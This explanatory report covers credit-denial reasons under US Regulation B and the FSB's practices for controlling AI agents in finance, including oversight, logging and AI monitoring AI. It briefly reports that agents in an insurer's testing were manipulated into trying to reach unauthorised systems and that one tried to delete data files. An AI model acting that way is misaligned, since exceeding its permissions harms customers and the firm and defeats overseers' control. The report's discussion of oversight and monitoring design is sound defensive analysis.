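Section 404 is meant to keep the accounts accurate, not to ensure good decisions. A bank could refuse a thousand reliable borrowers and still report its loans correctly. The refund in run B would also pass a Section 404 check, because the ledger records it correctly.

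### Reasons for each refusal

American law treats refusals of credit more strictly. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it has to give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that a lender can't simply state that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score" or didn't meet its internal standards.

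The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, explains in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, how a lender should choose the reasons it gives an applicant. They must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out any principal reason. The CFPB adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

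The official commentary on Regulation B, the US rule on equal credit opportunity, accepts two ways of using a scorecard to identify the main reasons for denying credit. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and picks the factors with the biggest shortfalls. The average can come from applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or from all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

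Suppose an invented scorecard has three factors and a pass mark of 150. An applicant scores 130, so the lender refuses the loan.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in the past two years | 60 | 65 | 5 | 90 | 30 |
| Share of card limits in use | 30 | 50 | 20 | 55 | 25 |
| Time in current job | 40 | 37 | −3 | 45 | 5 |
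| Total | 130 | 152 | 22 | 190 | 60 |

If sᵢ is the applicant's points for factor i and aᵢ is the average, the shortfall is dᵢ = aᵢ − sᵢ. The scorecard only adds points up, so the shortfalls account for the whole gap between the applicant and the average:

d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃) − (s₁ + s₂ + s₃)

With the first method, the shortfalls add up to 5 + 20 − 3 = 22 points, and the main reason is the share of card limits in use. With the second, they add up to 30 + 25 + 5 = 60, and the main reason is late payments. Both calculations are exact, but the first compares this applicant with people who barely passed, and the second with people in general. A notice that gave the two largest shortfalls would list the same reasons either way. The first method is probably more useful to somebody who wants to reapply, because 20 more points for card use would have been enough.

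When a lender combines a scorecard with human judgement, the reasons it gives for refusing a loan must come from the part the applicant failed. If the applicant passes the scorecard and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must be ones the officer considered.

### What complex models change

The sum works because each factor contributes the same points whatever the others are. In many machine-learning models, a factor's effect depends on the others. Suppose the lender's new model deducts 30 points only when an applicant both uses most of their card limits and has been in their job for less than a year. An applicant with both problems scores 130. Fixing either problem, or both, would raise the score to 160.

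Each problem alone is therefore responsible for 30 points, which makes 60 points in total for a gap of only 30. One common solution, the *Shapley value*, averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could change. Here it gives each problem 15 points, so the total matches the gap. Fixing one problem would bring the score to 160, above the pass mark of 150, but an applicant who saw the 15-point figure could reasonably conclude that it would bring the score only to 145.

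A notice that listed both factors would still be fair in this example. When hundreds of factors interact, which four count as the largest could depend on the explanation method or on the average the lender uses for comparison. The lender can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a model that adds up the separate effect of each factor, though that model may be less accurate.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that a lender can't use an algorithm too complex for it to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. In a 2023 circular, the CFPB added that lenders can't rely on the checklist in its sample forms when none of the listed reasons fits. For example, if a model refuses somebody because of frequent overdrafts, the lender can't tick "insufficient number of credit references provided".

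The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. *Federal Agency Interpretation*, from the National Consumer Law Center in the US, notes that the bureau didn't dispute their content in the withdrawal notice and cited a general policy against issuing guidance.

The duty to give reasons still applies because it comes from the Act and the regulation. The CFPB changed other parts of Regulation B from July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes three changes, which concern discrimination claims based on a policy's effects, statements that discourage applicants, and special-purpose credit programmes. A lender with a complex model has the same duty as before, but less official help in interpreting it.

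### Whether the reasons record the decision state

A refusal notice contains much less than a decision record would. The lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding "too short". The notice also doesn't have to include the applicant's points or the version of the scorecard.

Suppose a credit bureau wrongly attributes someone else's $9,000 card balance to the applicant. The notice would list the share of card limits in use as a reason, which would accurately describe how the scorecard worked but wouldn't reveal the false balance. Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose that they used a credit report, so the applicant knows where to look for a mistake.

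The lender's own files usually contain more. Regulation B requires the lender to keep the application and the information used to evaluate it, for 25 months in most consumer cases. If the lender also keeps each version of the scorecard, a reviewer can recalculate the 130 points and find the $9,000 that reduced them. A reviewer can do the same with a saved machine-learning model, even if the reasons given for its score are only approximate.

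The reasons a lender gives for a scorecard's decision are also much better evidence than a language model's explanation of its own decision, because the lender calculates them from the points that produced the decision.

### The EU's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of logging events automatically throughout their lifetime. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness or setting their credit scores. It does not include assessing companies for loans or detecting financial fraud. A points table that only applies rules written by people might not count as an AI system, in which case the Act would not cover it.

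Under Article 12, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and supervise its operation. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the article also lists what the logs must record, including the input data that led to a match. It has no such list for credit scoring. A lender could reasonably argue that a log of times, errors and version changes is enough, although it wouldn't show which balance the model used for a particular applicant. Technical standards may settle whether such a log is enough.

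The EU has also postponed the duty. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments known as the Digital Omnibus moved the start date of the obligations for systems on this list from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers the part of the Act that contains Article 12.

Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them later. A lender could therefore use an older credit model for years without meeting the logging duty. Whether routine retraining counts as a substantial modification could matter a great deal, as the definition of a material change does for trading firms.

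### What these controls assume

Most of these controls were designed for a model that stays the same between reviews. A scorecard that a bank validates in March gives the same applicant the same points in June, unless somebody changes it. An agent may give different results even if the bank changes nothing. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC allows for this in its framework, suggesting that banks adjust the scope and frequency of their checks to account for non-determinism and continuous updates. An auditor would also have little basis for testing an agent's control only once.

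Validators also need an output they can compare with what actually happens, such as a predicted default rate of 4%. An agent's summary of an insurance application is harder to score, because somebody first has to decide what a correct summary should contain. The bank can score a sample of summaries by hand, but the result depends partly on the scorer's judgement, and the agent's next task may be of a different kind.

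The last assumption is that the decision happens in one step. This is true of a scorecard, which takes inputs and returns a total, but an agent might take ten steps before it recommends a loan. If each step were right 98% of the time, independently of the others, all ten would be right only about 82% of the time. Validating each step separately could therefore make the whole process look safer than it is.

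When a credit decision has two stages, Regulation B requires the lender to give reasons from the stage that the applicant failed. Suppose an agent reads an applicant's pay slips, mistakes a monthly salary for an annual one, and passes the figure to a scorecard that includes income. The applicant fails the scorecard, so the lender gives "income" as the reason. The scorecard did use income, and recalculating the score from the stored figure would produce the same result, so a reviewer would need the pay slips and a record of what the agent took from them to find the mistake.

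## How financial firms apply these controls to AI agents

Misread documents are already a practical problem for lenders that use AI. One regional bank built an assistant that reads the financial documents in small businesses' loan applications and drafts a credit proposal for staff. It cut drafting time from over a day to 15 minutes and extracted the data with more than 80% accuracy. If that accuracy is the share of figures extracted correctly, almost one in five could be wrong, and an approver who read only the draft couldn't tell which.

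The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, describes this bank without naming it. Its June consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), combines case studies with 12 recommended practices. The FSB published the final version on 15 October.

### What firms do with agents now

In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of financial-sector respondents said they were actively adopting agents, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. That figure appears to combine 29% running pilots with 23% who had gone further. Few firms seem to give agents much independence in important decisions. The FSB describes banks as cautious about using AI for core financial decisions, and it found little evidence that firms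 let generative AI trade entirely on its own. Some firms are exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare trade instructions.

The FSB writes its recommendations in the present tense (for instance, that firms place boundaries on agents), so readers can easily mistake them for findings about what firms do. The case studies are better evidence of actual practice, though outsiders can't check them because the firms are anonymous.

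| Control | What the June case studies describe | What the FSB recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Some banks list the tools each agent can use, and approve agents for defined purposes | The fewest permissions that the task needs |
| Human approval | One bank's analysts approve every fraud rule that an agent proposes | Approval of high-risk actions, and of payments above a certain value |
| Monitoring by other AI systems | No example in the section on human oversight | Automated alerts, and in some cases another agent as monitor |
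| Logging | Inventories that track approvals and known problems | Records of an agent's key intermediate steps |

In the most detailed case, a large international bank built an agent to look for new scam patterns in its payments and digital banking data. The agent judges how serious each pattern is and proposes a rule to detect it. The bank's fraud analysts review every rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. The FSB credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period a year earlier. This before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the fall was due to the agent.

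This arrangement avoids much of the difficulty with run B because the agent produces a policy instead of a payment. Analysts can test a proposed rule on last month's transactions and count the honest customers it would have stopped. They also need to review each rule only once, however many payments it later screens. If the agent proposed 20 rules a month and each took two hours to review, the work would take 40 hours whether the bank handled a million payments or a hundred million. Reviewers of a refund agent can't save time this way because every dispute has its own evidence.

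Some large international banks keep a central inventory of their AI systems that records each system's purpose, risk rating, dependencies, responsible staff and approvals. For agents, some also record the tools they can use and the guardrails around them. Where several departments reuse the same agent, some banks record its permitted uses and known risks in one place. The more mature organisations *certify* an agent, meaning staff review it and approve it for use within set boundaries.

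At the invented bank, certification could stop the lending team from using the refund agent to read pay slips, a task nobody had tested it for. It would not help anyone tell run A from run B, because the agent has the same certificate in both.

Certification also can't guarantee that an agent will stay within its boundaries. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study of a large life insurer from the final report. During testing, agents could be manipulated into trying to reach systems they had no authority to use, and one agent tried to delete data files. This is another reason to enforce permissions outside the model.

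Financial firms and regulators have also published shared guidance. Singapore's central bank convened Project MindForge, a consortium of financial institutions, industry associations and technology companies, which in March 2026 released a toolkit for managing AI risk. In the UK, the Cross-Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), a forum of public bodies and firms, maintains a library of crisis scenarios for firms to test themselves against. The 2026 edition includes a scenario in which a criminal uses generative AI and agents to get past a firm's internal controls, create staff accounts and use them to commit theft and fraud. Even a complete log could then show every transaction under the name of an employee who doesn't exist.

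These publications document what the industry considers sensible. They aren't evidence of how many firms follow the advice.

### The 12 practices

Four of the FSB's practices concern the whole organisation, and the other eight concern individual uses of AI. Most apply to any AI system, but each applies to agents in a particular way.

| Practice | What it could mean for an agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Strategic direction | The board decides which decisions software may never make alone |
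| 2. Governance and accountability | The firm names who answers for the agent, and keeps its testers separate from its developers |
| 3. Risk management and documentation | The inventory covers the agent, and logs show its instructions and software versions |
| 4. Adaptability | Staff treat a near miss as a reason to re-examine the controls |
| 5. Materiality and risk | The firm rates the importance of the task separately from the harm the agent could do |
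| 6. Selection | The firm considers whether a simpler system would do the job |
| 7. Data governance | The firm controls what the agent reads, remembers and reuses |
| 8. Explainability | Reviewers can trace the steps that led to a result |
| 9. Performance | Tests cover whether the agent's actions were appropriate, as well as whether it reached its goal |
| 10. Human oversight | People can approve, watch, stop or overrule the agent |
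| 11. Cyber security | The agent and any agents it directs have the minimum access they need |
| 12. Outside suppliers | Contracts let the firm monitor the supplier and obtain information from it |

Practice 5 distinguishes the importance of an agent's task from the harm the agent could do. An agent that sorts incoming post has an unimportant task, but it could do a great deal of harm if it can open every customer's file. A firm that based its controls only on the importance of the task would supervise this agent too lightly.

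Practice 9 covers the steps an agent takes as well as the outcome. In run B, a test of the outcome alone would pass the refund if the goods never arrived. The FSB would also ask whether the agent's steps were appropriate, and it was inappropriate to pay based on a blank reply. The FSB calls the assessment of agents' performance an active area of research and offers no established method for scoring their steps.

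The practices are voluntary, and the FSB expects smaller firms and less risky uses to need fewer of them. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the June draft, nevertheless predicts that the practices will influence supervisors and advises firms to compare their own governance with the FSB's framework.

### Human oversight at scale

Under Practice 10, the June draft lists six common forms of human oversight. They differ in how much people do and when they do it.

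| Form | How it works | The refund in run B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person approves every decision | Stopped if the person sees the blank reply and questions it |
| AI-in-the-loop | Software raises alerts, and a person responds | Found if the software checks for blank replies |
| Human-on-the-loop | A person steps in periodically or when something seems wrong | Missed if the agent reports high confidence |
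| Human-in-command | People decide how much autonomy the agent has, and set its limits | Allowed, because $450 is under the limit |
| Kill switch | People can halt or restrict the agent | Paid, but the bank can prevent more refunds like it |
| Contestability | People can appeal against a result | Paid, and reviewed only if someone complains |

The FSB warns that real-time human monitoring becomes impractical as firms use more agents, because an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake at any of them. Suppose each of the invented bank's 10,000 monthly refund runs had 200 steps. Checking every step for ten seconds would take about 5,600 hours a month, so the bank would need around 35 people to watch one agent.

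Approving selected actions takes far less time than watching continuously. If 500 disputes a month exceeded the $500 limit and each took ten minutes to review, one employee could handle them in about half their working hours. Approval can therefore remain practical long after continuous watching becomes impossible. But the bank has to choose the right actions to review, because Run B never reaches a person if the amount is the only trigger.

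The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* fairly describes part of the FSB's June draft. The FSB accepts that AI may have to do some of the monitoring, and that detecting an agent's errors may sometimes require another agent. It adds that the firm and the individuals responsible remain accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

A monitoring model could save the bank a lot of work. Suppose it reviews all 10,000 refunds, of which 100 rest on a timed-out lookup. It flags 90 of those, and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900, or 198. Investigating all 288 alerts would take staff 48 hours a month at ten minutes each. However, fewer than a third of the alerts would be real, and Citigroup's experience in 2022 suggests that staff may stop paying attention when there are too many.

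The bank also couldn't assume that the monitor would find 90 of the 100. If the monitor received the same blank text as the refund agent, it might make the same mistake, especially if both used the same model. A monitor that received the lookup's actual status could detect this fault more easily, and the bank could use a one-line rule instead of a monitor for this fault.

Firms need to check their human reviewers too. The FSB lists the belief that human involvement guarantees effective oversight as a misconception, and it recommends investigating reviewers who always approve an agent's proposals. Approval rates alone don't show whether a reviewer is careful, though. If 1% of the refunds a reviewer receives are faulty, even a perfect reviewer would approve all of the next 100 about 37% of the time. The bank could learn more by occasionally including a refund with a known fault to see whether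 the reviewer notices.

For agents that move money, the draft suggests requiring one or two people to approve transactions above a certain value, keeping agents away from payment systems so that a person has to make each payment, and maintaining an audit trail. That person could catch the mistake in run B, provided the agent passed on the merchant's reply and not just its own conclusion. An approval can also go out of date before the payment is made, a problem that state-bound approvals address.

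### How much of a run the FSB would record

The June draft recommends monitoring and documenting an agent's process, including key intermediate steps. The record may include the agent's reasoning for each decision, the data and tools it accessed, the final outcome, and the agent's own assessment of whether it succeeded. Under Practice 3, firms may also save the versions of an agent's instructions and the model's written reasoning.

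This is much closer to a decision record than the order records that trading firms keep. But a log of "tools accessed" could still omit the blank reply in run B and include only the agent's statement that the merchant had confirmed non-delivery.

The FSB recommends saving a model's reasoning to help explain its outputs, but that reasoning is often incomplete, and the provider of a hosted model may supply only a summary. The draft partly addresses the problem of limited access. Where a supplier restricts a firm's access to settings or earlier versions, the draft recommends a contract that entitles the firm to timely information, along with other controls to compensate.

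The draft recommends looking for unusual patterns in an agent's tool use, such as database queries that its task doesn't require. This is a sensible way to catch an agent that exceeds its role or is under an attacker's influence. In run B, the agent queried the right system about the right parcel, so its tool use would look normal.

The FSB also distinguishes *global explainability*, which describes how a system usually behaves, from *local explainability*, which traces how it reached a particular result. For the refund agent, a global explanation might be that it pays 95% of customers whose merchants confirm non-delivery. A bank can calculate that rate from many runs and use it to spot a change in the agent's behaviour. A customer or merchant with a complaint needs a local explanation, which depends on what the bank saved from the run that handled their case.

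### What changed in the final report

The FSB strengthened its advice on agents after the consultation. In its final report, it calls for more intensive human oversight of higher-risk uses and tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB attributed the changes to feedback, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. DIGIT adds that the final text covers documentation, transparency and outside suppliers in more detail.

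The June draft already suggested human approval for high-risk actions, large transactions and steps outside an agent's original scope, so the new advice on triggers seems to be mainly a change of emphasis. The change still seems useful, because a firm that must define its triggers in advance has to think about what makes an action risky.

The quality of the evidence may be a better trigger for human review than the amount of money. Suppose the invented bank sent every refund with a failed lookup to a person. If 1% of lookups timed out, staff would have 100 extra cases a month, or about 17 hours' work at ten minutes each, and run B would be among them. Lowering the $500 limit to $400 would also catch run B, but staff would then have to review every well-documented refund between those amounts too. The evidence trigger depends on the software recording the timeout. If the bank's systems turned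 the failure into blank text, the trigger would have to look for that instead.

The FSB also dropped a recommendation that firms adapt their personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". It now asks firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

The comparison with employees had some merit. Banks have long given staff individual logins, limited authority and a second person to approve their work, and these controls are also useful for agents. But the comparison could also mislead. An agent that misreads blank replies may do so in every dispute the bank handles, while a clerk with the same fault affects only their own cases. A clerk who handles refunds well can probably learn to read pay slips, but a bank would need to test an agent before assuming the same. The underlying controls remain without the phrase, so firms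 probably lose little by removing it.

### Existing rules in the UK and the United States

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relies mainly on its existing rules and hasn't written a separate rulebook for AI agents. The existing rules include the senior managers regime, under which named executives are accountable for particular parts of a firm. If a bank's agent harms customers, the FCA can use the regime to identify the executive responsible for that part of the bank, but not to establish whether the agent complied with the rules.

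In July 2026 the FCA published a review of AI in retail finance, known as the Mills Review. It followed criticism of the regulators by members of Parliament, according to Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes 'landmark' AI review* (2026). In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which collects examples of good practice and areas for improvement. The examples come from its supervision of firms, its contacts with the industry and testing programmes such as AI Live Testing.

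Examples can be easier to follow than a general duty because they show what a regulator thinks of a real arrangement. They are also quicker to update than rules. But a firm whose agent works differently has to guess which features of an example mattered. A bank might copy an approval step that the regulator praised without realising that it worked only because the approver could see the original documents.

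American bank regulators have also avoided detailed rules for agents. Their model risk guidance excludes agents, and the OCC's November framework for examiners creates no new requirements. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reported in July that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has argued that low-risk uses of AI should be regulated more lightly. Bowman also chairs the FSB committee to which firms addressed comments on the June draft. The FSB likewise recommends lighter controls for low-risk uses, but a regulator has to know what an agent can do before classing its use as low-risk.

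American brokers have to decide which parts of an agent's run the law requires them to keep. The SEC's long-standing recordkeeping rule, Rule 17a-4, covers communications that a broker sends or receives, including internal ones, if they relate to its business. Suppose a broker's employee asks an agent to prepare a trade for a client. The agent looks up prices, works through several options and emails the client a recommendation.

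| Part of the run | Is it a record under the rule? |
|---|---|
| Email to the client | Clearly yes |
| Employee's request to the agent | Probably, since it resembles an internal message about the firm's business |
| Prices that the agent received from a tool | Uncertain, because software requested them and software replied |
| Options the agent considered and rejected | Uncertain, because it sent them to nobody |

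A broker that kept only the records most clearly required would have the instruction and the recommendation, but might lose the record of everything that happened between them. Other rules may require some of the missing items, such as the details of any order that followed. FINRA considers its existing rules to apply to generative AI as they do to other technology. It has also suggested that firms store logs of prompts and outputs and track which version of a model they used, but this doesn't settle whether the law requires them to do so.

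Keeping fewer records saves a broker money and also leaves it with less to hand over if a regulator or an unhappy client later demands its records. Those records might include a rejected option that turned out better than the one the broker recommended. Firms with more to hide therefore have less reason to keep a full record, unless they have a clear duty to do so.

### How prescriptive the rules should be

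The consultation drew comments from banks, technology companies and individuals. The FSB's *Summary of document history* (2026) lists trade groups such as the American Bankers Association and businesses such as the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Many respondents have a financial interest in the outcome. Banks would have to pay for stricter controls, while companies that insure, test or monitor agents could gain customers. Their arguments may still be sound, but this interest is a reason to check those arguments against the text being criticised.

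The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other capital markets firms, wants the FSB to keep to broad principles. GFMA (2026) asks that supervisors not turn the practices and case studies into prescriptive rules. There is a good argument for this position, since the FSB itself describes the governance of agents as rapidly evolving and detailed rules can go out of date quickly. The EU's rules for trading algorithms, for example, list dozens of fields but don't mention machine learning. A case study that suits a large international bank could also be a poor model for a small lender.

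Broad principles are harder to enforce. The FSB often asks for controls "where appropriate", so a bank that kept no record of tool results could claim that it had judged such records unnecessary, and an examiner would have little basis for disputing this. Stephen T, who responded to the consultation as an individual, therefore proposes additions that would "convert an aspiration into an examinable control". One is that firms should test whether they can deactivate an agent, because the FSB concedes that overriding an agent's actions may be difficult or impossible.

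Such a test would be demanding because stopping an agent partway through a run can leave work unfinished. The invented bank's agent might have told a customer to expect a refund that it hadn't yet paid, or sent a payment without updating the ledger. A useful test would interrupt runs at different points and check whether staff could find and finish the incomplete cases. The regulator could require this test without telling the bank how to build its agent, which would address much of GFMA's concern about prescriptive rules.

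Two other respondents want changes to how the controls work. GOLDAi argues that firms should keep authorisation separate from the model. The June draft partly supports this by recommending that firms give agents minimum permissions and keep them away from payment systems. But it also recommends that firms define prohibited actions, and it doesn't always specify what should enforce the prohibition. A bank could therefore put its refund limit in the agent's prompt and believe it had complied, whereas GOLDAi's proposal would require something like a gateway. The proposal wouldn't stop the refund in run B, because separating authorisation from the model doesn't add a condition about evidence.

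Erik P objects that the FSB's controls for agents all operate before or after an action, and proposes a signed receipt for each action as a remedy. The criticism is a little too strong, because the June draft also recommends documenting an agent's reasoning and use of tools at intermediate steps, which software would have to capture while the agent worked. It more fairly describes the controls that the draft sets out most firmly, such as approvals beforehand and reviews afterwards. The details of the advice on intermediate steps are optional, and the section on human oversight doesn't explain how to protect a log from later changes.

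Signed receipts would help with that last problem, but a merchant who wanted to challenge the refund in run B would also need the receipt to include the blank reply.
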